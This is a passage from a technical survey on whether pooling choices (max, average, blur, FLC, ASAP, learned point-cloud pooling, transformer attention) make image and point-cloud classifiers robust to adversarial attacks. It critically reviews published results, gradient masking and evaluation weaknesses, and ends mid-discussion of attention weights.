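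In a smaller network, where the strided and max-pooled versions had the same number of parameters, FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.1$ left accuracies of 46.0% and 45.6%, which is no real difference. The scale of $\varepsilon$ is also unclear. On MNIST the budgets go up to 10, and the max-pooled network keeps 99.1% accuracy at 0.3. A smaller FGSM step, on pixels between 0 and 1, ruined the accuracy of Goodfellow and colleagues' network, so these budgets can't be on the usual scale. The comparisons within each table are still fair, but the figures aren't comparable with those from other papers.

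### Why the results disagree

The studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest, because Matoba and colleagues never tested average pooling. Max pooling could be worse than average pooling and still better than a strided convolution that has to learn everything from the data.

The studies also differ in training. Zheng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used adversarial training, while Matoba and colleagues describe only ordinary training. An undefended network usually has almost no robustness to a strong attack, so its FGSM score mostly measures how weak a single-step attack is. Max pooling can weaken that step further by hiding the gradient of the second-largest value in each pooling window, though an attack with more steps largely avoids this problem.

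Results from spiking networks, which pass on brief pulses instead of continuous numbers, call for similar caution. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that replacing max pooling with average pooling sharply lowered accuracy under FGSM and PGD, to 8.61% at best. It attributes max pooling's advantage to sparser gradients. But sparse gradients also hinder both attacks, so the advantage may be due to gradient masking. An attack that uses no gradients, or one with a smoothed backward pass, could show whether the robustness is real.

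Repeated runs don't fully settle the question either. Matoba and colleagues used three seeds, which guards against a lucky run but not against a weak attack. Zheng and colleagues used stronger attacks but give single figures, and Xu and colleagues also give single figures for max against average pooling. None of the three studies ran AutoAttack on that comparison. For now, average pooling probably has a small advantage after adversarial training. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports that the choice of pooling also matters in transformers, at least under FGSM.

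### Aliasing as a rival explanation

Pooling may be vulnerable to attack less because it takes a maximum than because the feature map is downsampled carelessly. According to the sampling theorem, as stated in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022), sampling a signal $s$ times per unit of length fully determines it if it contains no frequency of $s/2$ or higher. Otherwise, the samples could also belong to a different, lower-frequency signal.

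Here are two waves sampled at eight points, one with a single cycle and the other with three.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Three cycles | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

Eight samples are enough to tell the waves apart. A stride of 2 keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, where both waves have the values 1, 0, −1, 0. Four samples can represent at most two cycles, so the faster wave now looks like the slower one.

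An attacker could use this to turn a fine pattern that people barely notice into a broad one that later layers respond to. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba show this with a toy system that computes horizontal brightness changes with a stride. The attacker sets the pixels that the stride keeps to produce the desired output, and uses the discarded pixels to hide the change. Changes of at most 16 brightness levels completely altered the output.

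Max pooling can cause aliasing because its stride discards positions, and because taking a maximum is a non-linear operation that can create new high frequencies before the stride. In Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, max pooling averaged 0.26 on a measure of aliasing over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and plain striding averaged 0.17, but the spread between images was as large as these averages.

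The evidence that attacks exploit aliasing is mixed. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, cite their earlier finding that adversarially robust networks had less aliasing in their downsampling layers than ordinary ones. Aliasing could cause the vulnerability, or adversarial training could reduce both. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) found aliasing in roughly half of the frequency components inside its networks, even on clean images. PGD attacks raised that share only slightly, so the paper argues that aliasing is probably not the main weakness. But it measured how many components were aliased, and an attack could also increase the aliasing in components that already had it.

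### Blurring before the stride

Zhang's blur pooling, from 2019, smooths a feature map before discarding positions. With max pooling, it takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then applies the stride. A simple blur weights each value by ½ and each of its two neighbours by ¼. This turns the repeating signal 1, 0, 1, 0 into ½ everywhere, so the output is the same whichever positions the stride keeps.

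The same blur only weakens the three-cycle wave. The table shows how much of each wave reaches the smaller map, if the signal repeats at its ends.

| Downsampling | One cycle | Three cycles, as a false slow wave |
|---|---|---|
| Every second value | 100% | 100% |
| Mean of each pair | 92% | 38% |
| Blur, then every second value | 85% | 15% |
| Ideal low-pass filter | 100% | 0% |

Average pooling is a crude blur, which could explain some of its advantage. A wider blur would remove more of the false wave but also more of the real one.

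Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba add a second blur before max pooling to limit the frequencies that the maximum creates. They also change the ReLU so that at least 60% of each feature map passes through it, which they call essential for robustness. Together with adversarial training, these changes improved results under L2 attacks and made them little or no worse under L∞ attacks. The gain therefore doesn't come from pooling alone. They also argue that gradient masking isn't a concern because their layers have derivatives and the networks train properly. That argument is unreliable, since k-WTA networks also trained properly but still gave PGD misleading gradients.

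### Choosing the grid with the largest norm

Adaptive polyphase sampling, which Chaman and Dokmanić proposed in 2020, keeps the stride but chooses where it starts. A stride of 2 can keep any of four grids, formed by combining even or odd rows with even or odd columns. The method keeps the grid with the largest norm. If the image shifts by a whole pixel and wraps around at the edges, the same values move to another grid, and the method selects that grid instead. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) notes that this makes the network's output fully invariant to such shifts but doesn't remove aliasing.

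Choosing the grid with the largest norm brings back a winner, now one for the whole map instead of one for each window. Switching winners is more dangerous here than in max pooling because it can make the output jump, which max pooling can't do. The row 0.6, 0, 0, 0.59 has two possible grids, (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.59), and the first is chosen because its norm is larger. If an attacker raises the last entry by 0.02, the output becomes (0, 0.61), an L2 change of 0.86. In a smooth map, neighbouring grids hold similar values, so switches should be easy to cause but fairly harmless. An evaluation should check for jumps in the loss, as with k-WTA.

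### FrequencyLowCut pooling

FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling, introduced by Grabinski and colleagues, removes aliasing completely by downsampling in the frequency domain instead of the spatial domain. For a map $f$ of height $M$ and width $N$, it works as follows.

1. A Fourier transform computes
$$\hat f_{k,l}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n} f_{m,n}\,\exp\!\Big(\!-2\pi i\Big(\frac{km}{M}+\frac{ln}{N}\Big)\Big),$$
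with $m$ and $n$ running over the map's rows and columns. This measures how strongly the map contains a wave with $k$ cycles down and $l$ cycles across.
2. The layer rearranges the results so that the low frequencies are in the centre.
3. It keeps the central half along each axis, a quarter of all the values, and discards the rest.
4. It restores the original order and applies the inverse transform, which gives a map of half the height and half the width.

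In the example above, this keeps the one-cycle wave and removes the three-cycle wave before it can appear as a false wave. The layer has no settings to tune and, because it is linear, doesn't select a winning input as max pooling does. However, some of the filter's weights are negative, so an L∞ attacker who controls the map can amplify a perturbation, moving a single output by more than $\varepsilon$.

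Without adversarial training, FLC pooling barely improved robustness. In a PreAct ResNet-18, which normally shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions, it raised accuracy from 7.15% to 10.00% under PGD attacks limited to only one brightness level. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing isn't enough by itself.

The large effect came with FGSM adversarial training. Training on FGSM examples is faster than training on PGD examples, but it often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single step used in training and loses nearly all its resistance to attacks that take more steps. Grabinski and colleagues observed that aliasing rises when this happens. They trained the same network with several kinds of downsampling on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of eight levels.

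| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Standard, training stopped early | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
| Blur pooling | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| Blur pooling with learned filters | 90.35% | 77.39% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

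FGSM barely affects the standard network, but the network fails completely under AutoAttack, an extreme case of gradient masking. FLC pooling has the lowest FGSM score and by far the highest AutoAttack score. Blur pooling fails despite reducing aliasing. In a larger WideResNet, the AutoAttack score was 28.54% with early stopping and 38.37% with FLC pooling.

On CIFAR-100, where none of the networks overfitted in this way, FLC pooling scored 15.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 11.13% for the standard network. Most of its advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from preventing that overfitting. Its results on CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, look wrong because it scored 49.61% under AutoAttack but only 36.28% under PGD. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should be the stronger attack. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack works less well on datasets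 its creators didn't tune it for.

### The successor to FLC pooling

FLC pooling cuts off the high frequencies abruptly, which leaves faint ripples around sharp edges. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper try to remove these ripples with aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP). Before the cut, ASAP multiplies the frequencies by a Hamming window, a set of weights that gradually fades out the higher ones. Grabinski and colleagues trained four networks five times each, without adversarial training, and attacked them with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

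| Network | Standard | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.49% | 74.17% | 75.06% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.36% | 66.30% | 71.24% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 68.75% | 65.95% | 67.98% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.55% | 77.65% | 78.24% |

ASAP beats FLC pooling every time, but standard downsampling beats both in the PreAct ResNet-18, where FLC pooling had earlier given a small gain. The attack budget must also have been very small, because undefended networks lose almost all their accuracy at a budget of eight levels. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper report that, with FGSM adversarial training, ASAP also prevents catastrophic overfitting and does better than FLC pooling against PGD attacks.

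### Preventing the same failure without new pooling

A designer who wants fast adversarial training can also change the training instead of the downsampling. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested several such methods with AutoAttack on a PreAct ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and reported averages over three runs.

| Training method | 8 levels | 12 levels | 16 levels |
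|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random starting point | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with added noise (N-FGSM) | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% |
| FGSM with a penalty on uneven gradients (GradAlign) | 44.82% | 30.05% | 19.60% |

All three do better at eight levels than the 36.69% for FLC pooling. The training schedules may differ, so the gap of 6 to 8 points isn't an exact comparison. Still, these results show that a network can avoid catastrophic overfitting at this budget without alias-free pooling. Training with N-FGSM, once with standard downsampling and once with FLC pooling or ASAP, would show whether removing aliasing itself adds any robustness.

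## Do learned pooling layers resist attack?

Average pooling and FLC pooling combine values by a fixed rule. Adversarial training can adjust a learned pooling rule along with the filters around it. The best evidence that this helps comes from point clouds, where a network pools each feature over a whole set of points. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) compares nine pooling rules under the same adversarial training.

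They turned to adversarial training after breaking two other defences. One, DUP-Net, removes outlying points and then fills in new ones. Its accuracy was 84.5% against an attack on the classifier alone, but 0% against an attack designed to account for the removal step.

### The learned rules

Let $f_i$ be the list of features that the network computes for point $i$, and $n$ the number of points. Attention pooling, from *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), gives each point one weight:

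$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i f_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(w^{\top}\tanh(Vf_i)\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\!\big(w^{\top}\tanh(Vf_k)\big)} .$$

Training sets the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$. The rule's original purpose was to classify collections of items and show which items mattered most, not to resist attacks. Sun and colleagues call this rule ATT. They also tested ATT-GATE, which multiplies each tanh output by a second trained factor between 0 and 1, and PMA, which uses four sets of weights.

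The other learned rules sort the points. Let $s_{i,j}$ be the $i$-th largest value of feature $j$ over all the points. FSPool learns a weight for each rank and each feature:

$$g_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{i,j}\,s_{i,j}.$$

A weight of 1 on the top rank and 0 on the rest gives max pooling. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the middle of the list gives the median.

SoftPool (which is unrelated to softmax pooling) keeps whole points together. For each feature $j$ it puts the points in descending order of that feature, keeps the first $k$ with all their other features, and runs a convolution over them:

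$$g_j=\mathrm{Conv}\big(f_{\pi_j(1)},\dots,f_{\pi_j(k)}\big),$$

where $\pi_j(i)$ is the point in $i$-th place. Sun and colleagues used $k=32$ and only eight features per point, because the method becomes expensive with more.

They designed the last rule, DeepSym, themselves. It sorts each feature separately, as FSPool does, but passes the sorted list through a small fully connected network that all the features share:

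$$g_j=\mathrm{MLP}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

The prime means the features go through another linear map before sorting. A ReLU sets many values to zero, which Sun and colleagues say makes the sorted order unstable. The shared network has five layers, with 512, 128, 32, 8 and 1 units.

The earlier PointNet example shows how attention differs from sorting. Point A has the features 0.9 and 0.2, B has 0.4 and 0.8, and C has 0.5 and 0.3, so max pooling outputs 0.9 and 0.8. ATT gives each point one weight for both features, so it can output 0.9 for the first only by giving A all the weight, which makes the second output 0.2. FSPool sorts each feature separately, into 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, so it can give the most weight to A in the first and B in the second. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for both features, it outputs 0.68 and 0.53.

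### What adversarial training made of them

The experiments used PointNet and two related networks, DeepSets and DSS, whose earlier layers also receive a summary of the whole set of points. The data came from ModelNet40, with 9,843 objects for training and 2,468 for testing, each reduced to 1,024 points with coordinates between −1 and 1. The attacker could move every point by up to $\varepsilon=0.05$ along each axis. Sun and colleagues trained the networks against PGD attacks of 7 steps and tested them against attacks of 200 steps.

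| Pooling | PointNet, clean | PointNet, robust | DeepSets, robust | DSS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| ATT | 73.5% | 22.1% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| ATT-GATE | 75.1% | 23.2% | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| PMA | 73.9% | 25.4% | 20.9% | 23.9% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% | 24.9% | 26.5% |
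| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

In PointNet, DeepSym doubles the robust accuracy of max pooling and has slightly better clean accuracy. Its advantage in robust accuracy is much smaller elsewhere. In DeepSets, DeepSym beats plain summation by 2.1 points and trails FSPool by 0.5, which means little because each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points with 2,468 test objects. Sorting still clearly improves clean accuracy in DeepSets, which is 74.2% with DeepSym and 54.1% with summation.

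Sun and colleagues report that DeepSym gains an average of 10.8 points over the default networks. That figure compares DeepSym with max pooling in all three networks, but DSS normally uses summation. Compared with each network's actual default pooling, the average gain is 9.6 points.

Training with 20 PGD steps per example instead of 7 widened the gap. PointNet reached 47.0% with DeepSym and 40.5% with SoftPool, but 18.5% with max pooling. DeepSym also led after one-step training on ModelNet10, a smaller ten-class dataset, with 45.2% compared with 27.3% for max pooling. On ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects, DeepSym reached 22.8% and max pooling 16.8%. SoftPool reached 17.2% on those scans, below summation at 18.3%.

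### Why median pooling did worst

The median has the highest breakdown point of the fixed rules, yet it gave the lowest robust accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss of a median-pooled network. Seven steps are too few, so the network trains on adversarial examples that are too easy.

The attack progresses slowly because raising one point moves the median only until another point becomes the middle one. Suppose five points have the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Raising the largest by 0.3 raises the maximum by 0.3, and the next step can raise the same point again. Raising the middle value by 0.3 takes it to 0.7, but the median rises only to 0.5, because another point is now in the middle. With 1,024 closely spaced values, each step moves the median very little. If a ReLU has set more than half the values of a feature to zero, the median of that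 feature is zero and passes back no gradient.

Even the 7.5% accuracy may be too high an estimate, because the median-pooled PointNet trained with 20 steps was still losing accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD, while the other pooling rules had mostly levelled off by 200. The masking is mild enough that an attacker can overcome it by running more steps, but it still spoils training, as k-WTA did.

Results with random damage can therefore be misleading about resistance to attack. *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (2023) found that max pooling failed badly with Gaussian noise or background outliers, while mean and median pooling remained accurate. But for PCT, a transformer for point clouds, the same paper reports similar error rates on corrupted data, 51.9% with max pooling and 52.7% with mean pooling. We can't predict from either result what happens when an attacker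 deliberately moves every point.

### Do the explanations hold?

Max pooling sends each feature's gradient back to a single point. PointNet has 1,024 features, and different features can take their maximum from different points, so Sun and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that max pooling fails because the other 1,023 points contribute nothing to learning. But many points may not supply the maximum for any feature, and these receive no gradient. A one-step attack doesn't move them, which may be why FGSM looks so weak in the following comparison on PointNet.

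| Pooling | FGSM | 200 small steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 72.8% | 24.3% | 48.5 |
| Median | 77.6% | 23.3% | 54.3 |
| Sum | 44.4% | 33.5% | 10.9 |
| ATT | 43.1% | 33.1% | 10.0 |
| FSPool | 61.3% | 45.4% | 15.9 |
| SoftPool | 62.1% | 47.6% | 14.5 |
| DeepSym | 61.4% | 52.5% | 8.9 |

The two weakest pooling rules score highest under FGSM. The max-pooled network resists a single-step attack but little else, much like the image networks that overfitted to FGSM training. The iterative attack in the table, the basic iterative method, is fairly weak. Each of its 200 steps covers only 1/200 of the budget, so it reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. That may explain why DeepSym scores higher against this attack than it ever does against PGD.

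Three gradient-free attacks did less damage to DeepSym than the iterative attacks did, and Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSym doesn't mask gradients. The test isn't very informative, because the same attacks also did far less damage than the iterative ones to the median-pooled network, whose gradients do slow an attacker down. The gradient-free attacks were limited to 2,000 queries to alter 3,072 coordinates, and the score-based ones used 32 queries per gradient estimate, which left them about 60 steps. DeepSym's accuracy had levelled off by 200 steps of PGD, which is better evidence that it doesn't mask gradients.

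SoftPool may be easier to attack, because a small change in its input can make its output jump. Suppose $k=1$, and point A has the features 0.51 and 0 while B has 0.50 and 1. When SoftPool ranks the points by their first feature, it keeps A and outputs 0.51 and 0. If an attacker raises B's first feature to 0.52, SoftPool keeps B and outputs 0.52 and 1. FSPool and DeepSym sort each feature separately, so two values are equal when they swap places and the output doesn't jump.

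The proposed explanation for attention is that it gives each point one weight for all its features, so the layer can do little more than take a weighted sum. The results for ATT are close to those for summation, which fits this. PMA has four sets of weights, which should relax the limit, but it beats ATT in only one of the three networks. Four sets may be too few for hundreds of features, or attention may be harder to train against an attack. Testing a version with a separate weight for every point and feature would help distinguish these possibilities.

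DeepSym also makes the network larger, which could improve robustness by itself. However, the sizes of the PointNet versions don't support a simple link between size and robustness.

| Pooling | Trained parameters | Robust accuracy after 7-step training |
|---|---|---|
| SoftPool | 355,328 | 30.1% |
| PMA | 652,136 | 25.4% |
| Max | 815,336 | 16.1% |
| ATT | 1,340,649 | 22.1% |
| DeepSym | 1,411,563 | 33.6% |
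| FSPool | 1,863,912 | 29.8% |
| ATT-GATE | 1,865,962 | 23.2% |

SoftPool has the fewest parameters but the second-highest robust accuracy, so depth is a more plausible alternative explanation for DeepSym's robustness than parameter count. DeepSym has fewer parameters than FSPool but five layers where FSPool has one, and Sun and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training favours deeper networks. They didn't test the natural control, a max-pooled PointNet with five extra layers after the pool.

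DeepSym adds 596,227 parameters to the max-pooled network, which is exactly the size of DeepSym's shared network, including normalisation. The linear map before the sorting would need more than a million weights for 1,024 features, so either the tested version didn't have it or the count leaves it out. In use, DeepSym took 3.10 milliseconds per object, compared with 2.21 for max pooling, and used about twice the memory.

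### The training recipe matters as much

*Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used the same dataset, budget and 200-step test as the earlier study. With 7-step adversarial training, an ordinary PointNet reached 33.6%, which happens to equal DeepSym's figure in the earlier study. A better learning-rate schedule and the removal of two unstable parts of the network raised this to 37.9%. The earlier study had also left those parts out, but got only 16.1% with max pooling.

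The two papers differ in the size of the PGD steps used in training and in the random changes made to the training objects. These differences evidently matter as much as the pooling rule. Sun, Koenig and colleagues also trained without random rotations, which improved the baseline results, but DeepSym still led by 13.6 points. Its lead might shrink under the better training settings. The later paper's main experiments don't include DeepSym, although three people worked on both papers.

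Two other changes helped more than DeepSym. PointNet reached 52.1% when it was first trained, under attack, to work out where shuffled pieces of an object belonged. DGCNN, a network that combines each point with its neighbours before the global pool, reached 62.0% with adversarial training alone. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that robust local features reduce a disturbed point's effect on the final output. If so, a good part of the defence can happen before the global pool.

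### What later work adds

No other group seems to have published a re-test of DeepSym. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) repeats the original finding, so it isn't independent support. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) trained networks on a mixture of added, removed and shifted points, and recommends better networks for reconstructing damaged objects. *APC* (2026) reports 84.7% accuracy under attack for PointNet on ModelNet40, also after training on several types of attack. *APC* used different attacks, so its result can't be compared with DeepSym's 47.0%.

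Attention pooling has had one apparent success. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *CAP*, replaced max pooling with an attention layer and trained the network to keep objects of different classes far apart in feature space. On PointNet, the average success rate of nine attacks fell from 70.2% to 2.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. For point $i$ with features $h_i$ and class $c$ with a trained vector $\omega_c$, the layer computes

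$$\alpha_{i,c}=\frac{\exp(h_i^{\top}\omega_c/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(h_i^{\top}\omega_{c'}/\tau)},\qquad \hat h_c=\sum_i\alpha_{i,c}\,h_i ,$$

and then mixes the lists $\hat h_c$ with one trained weight per class. The weights of each point add up to 1 over the classes, and not over the points as in ATT. Adding up $\hat h_c$ over all the classes therefore gives exactly $\sum_i h_i$, which is sum pooling. The layer can depart from summation only by treating the classes differently.

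The 2.7% is weak evidence, because DUP-Net does almost as well in the same table. The average success rate against DUP-Net is 7.3% on PointNet and 2.1% on DGCNN, the latter lower than CAP's 3.5%. Sun, Koenig and colleagues had already broken DUP-Net completely with an adaptive attack, so a low success rate for these nine attacks doesn't show that a defence is sound. An attack also counts as successful only if the network gives the wrong label that the attacker chose. Ding and colleagues increased the strength of one of the attacks and found that it had to distort the object beyond recognition to succeed, but they describe no attack designed around the attention layer or the training method.

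Their results also show that the evidence for DeepSym is incomplete. Against a PointNet that they trained on adversarial examples, one attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but another that kept the object's surface smooth succeeded every time. Sun, Koenig and colleagues trained and tested DeepSym only against attacks that shift points within an L∞ budget, not against attacks that add points or remove critical ones.

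Added points could be a particular problem for attention. Adding a point can't lower a maximum, but in ATT it takes weight from the others and so can lower the output. The tanh limits how much weight it can take. If the absolute values of the entries in $w$ add up to $S$, every score lies between $-S$ and $S$, and one added point can receive at most

$$\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-2S}}$$

of the total weight. With 1,024 points, that is 5% for $S=2$ but 96% for $S=5$. CAP's scores have no such built-in limit, although each point's weight for a class can't exceed 1. FSPool is exposed in another way, since one extreme value can move its output without limit unless training sets the weight of the top rank to zero.

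### From a thousand points to four pixels

An image network usually pools four values at a time, so max pooling blocks the gradient to three entries, compared with 1,023 in PointNet. If blocked gradients harm adversarial training, learned pooling should help image networks less. Results for fixed pooling rules are consistent with this. Summation beat max pooling by 9 points in PointNet, while Zheng and colleagues found that average pooling beat max pooling by only one or two points on CIFAR-10. The global pool at the end of an image network is an intermediate case, covering 16 or 49 positions in common designs.

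Several learned rules exist for images. Generalised-mean pooling, or GeM, raises the entries to a power $p$, averages them and takes the root:

$$y=\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad x_i\ge 0 .$$

Generalised-mean pooling gives the mean when $p=1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Mixed pooling outputs $a\max_i x_i+(1-a)\frac1m\sum_i x_i$ for a window of $m$ values, with $a$ learned in training. Local-importance pooling takes a weighted average, as attention pooling does, and a small network computes the weights from the feature map. FSPool, which applies learned weights to sorted values, would also work on a window of four.

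The sensitivity of most of these rules is easy to calculate. GeM is a scaled $p$-norm, so its L2 constant is $m^{-1/p}$ for $p\ge2$ and $1/\sqrt m$ for $p$ between 1 and 2. The constant for mixed pooling with $a$ between 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{a^2+(1-a^2)/m}$, and the constant for sorted weights is the L2 norm of the weights. The example window below again holds 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Rule, window of four | Output | L2 constant |
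|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| Sorted weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.620 | 0.55 |
| GeM, $p=3$ | 0.647 | 0.63 |
| Mixed, $a=½$ | 0.688 | 0.66 |
| Max | 0.9 | 1 |

All five have an L∞ constant of 1, so none gives an advantage in the pooling step against the usual L∞ attacks. Local-importance pooling is not guaranteed to stay within that limit, because an attacker can change its weights as well as the values it pools. Softmax pooling, a simple case of it, amplified a small L∞ change to the example window by about a fifth at a temperature of 0.1.

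Most attacks on GeM come from work on image retrieval, where a system pools the last feature map into a short description and looks for images with similar descriptions. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) trained a network to generate the perturbations. A generator trained against a VGG network with global max pooling was no less effective when the target used GeM or R-MAC, which combines maxima from several regions.

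Keeping the pooling rule secret doesn't give much protection in retrieval either. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) creates images that look nothing like a private query but return nearly the same results, and includes versions of the attack for systems whose global pooling is unknown. Such an attack could plausibly work whatever the pooling rule, because an image that matches the query's whole feature map also matches its pooled values. But retrieval attacks on undefended networks can't show how well learned pooling would work with adversarial training.

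For image classifiers, the tests are weaker. *A Closed-Form Learned Pooling for Deep Classification Networks* (2019) reports that its learned layer did better than the original network on 10 of 14 kinds of perturbation in a standard CIFAR-10 test. These perturbations, such as noise and rotation, were not designed to mislead that particular network. Matoba and colleagues replaced max pooling with learned strided convolutions and relied on FGSM to test the change. In PointNet, a ranking based on that attack would have put median and max pooling first.

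No well-known study has adversarially trained an image classifier with GeM, mixed or local-importance pooling and then attacked it with a method designed for that pooling layer, so we don't know whether any of these layers improves robustness. A direct test would train the same network several times with each type of pooling, and with fixed pooling plus extra layers to control for size. It would then attack every version with AutoAttack and a long PGD attack that uses a smoothed backward pass.

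## Do attention and capsule routing resist attack?

Max pooling keeps only the largest value, so an attacker can change its output by producing a larger one. Attention and capsule routing compute from the image how much weight to give each part, so a large value doesn't automatically determine the output. But an attacker who controls part of the image can also change the weights. When Sun, Koenig and colleagues added attention pooling to point-cloud networks and trained them against attacks, attention pooling did about as well as plain summation. Vision transformers use attention in every layer, which gives an attacker many more weights to target.

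### How dot-product attention selects

A vision transformer typically cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, trained matrices turn every token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_l\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

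Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the number inside each exponential is the score. A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Many vision transformers add a class token, which collects information from the patches. The classifier uses only that token, so the token's attention serves as global pooling.

The weights for each query add up to 1. If all 196 scores are equal, every token gets a weight of 1/196 and the output is the mean. Now suppose one token's score is 1 higher than each of the others, and we multiply every score by $\beta$.

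| $\beta$ | Weight of the leading token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 99% |

With large scores, attention therefore comes close to selecting a single token, much like max pooling. But attention selects a token by its score, and the token's value can be anything. Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score and have values of 0 and 10. If attention selected strictly one token, a tiny change in the scores would move the output from 0 to 10. Max pooling never jumps like this. The softmax smooths the jump, but the change can still be steep. With $\beta=10$ and only these two tokens, raising the second token's score by 0.1 before scaling moves the output from 5 to 7.3.

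### How one token captures the weight

If an attacker raises one of 196 equal scores by $s$, that token's weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+195}.$$

If softmax attention pools 196 tokens with equal scores, raising one token's score by $s=\ln 195\approx5.27$ gives that token half the weight. An increase of 7.47 gives it 90%, and 9.87 gives it 99%. Adding tokens barely helps the defender. With 2,500 tokens, an increase of 7.82 is still enough for half the weight, whereas average pooling gives each token only 0.04%.

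The attention score is a sum of many products, so small changes add up, as they do in a convolution. If the entries of a query have an average size of $m$, changing every entry of a key by $\eta$ in the right direction raises the score by $\sqrt{d_k}\,m\,\eta$. With $d_k=64$ and $m=1$, a change of 0.66 per entry is enough to give the key half the attention weight. One key can receive this much weight from many queries at once if the queries point in similar directions.

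Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, tested this on random tokens whose entries had mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Their query and key matrices multiplied each token by $-w$ and $w$. The attacker could change each entry of one token by up to $\varepsilon$, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token at least 99% of their attention weight. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked fell as $w$, $d_k$ or the size of $\mu$ increased. We would expect this because the attack raises the token's score by about $w^2|\mu|\sqrt{d_k}\,\varepsilon$ on average. A mean far from zero gives all the queries a common direction, so the attacker can move one key towards all of them.

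Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues multiplied the query and key matrices and measured the largest factor by which the product can stretch an input. In the first layer this was 61 for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and 175 for DeiT-B, which has the same design but a different training recipe. Before training it was 0.8. In the sixth layer the factors were 4.8 and 29. However, these figures describe the most sensitive direction, and a patch of pixels may not be able to push a token that way.

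### Why ordinary attacks overlook the weights

A patch can change both the values and the attention weights, and the gradient has a separate part for each. On a test image, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part for the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part for the values in ViT and DeiT. PGD's updates therefore depend mainly on the part for the values, almost as if the weights were constant.

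The capture formula shows how much the gradient can understate the effect of a large change in score. When all scores are equal, raising one token's score initially increases its weight by only 0.0051 per unit. A linear prediction for an increase of 5.27 is therefore a gain of 2.7 percentage points, but the actual gain is 49.5. Max pooling gives the attacker no gradient for the second-largest entry, while attention does give a gradient through the weights, but one too small to indicate how far they can shift.

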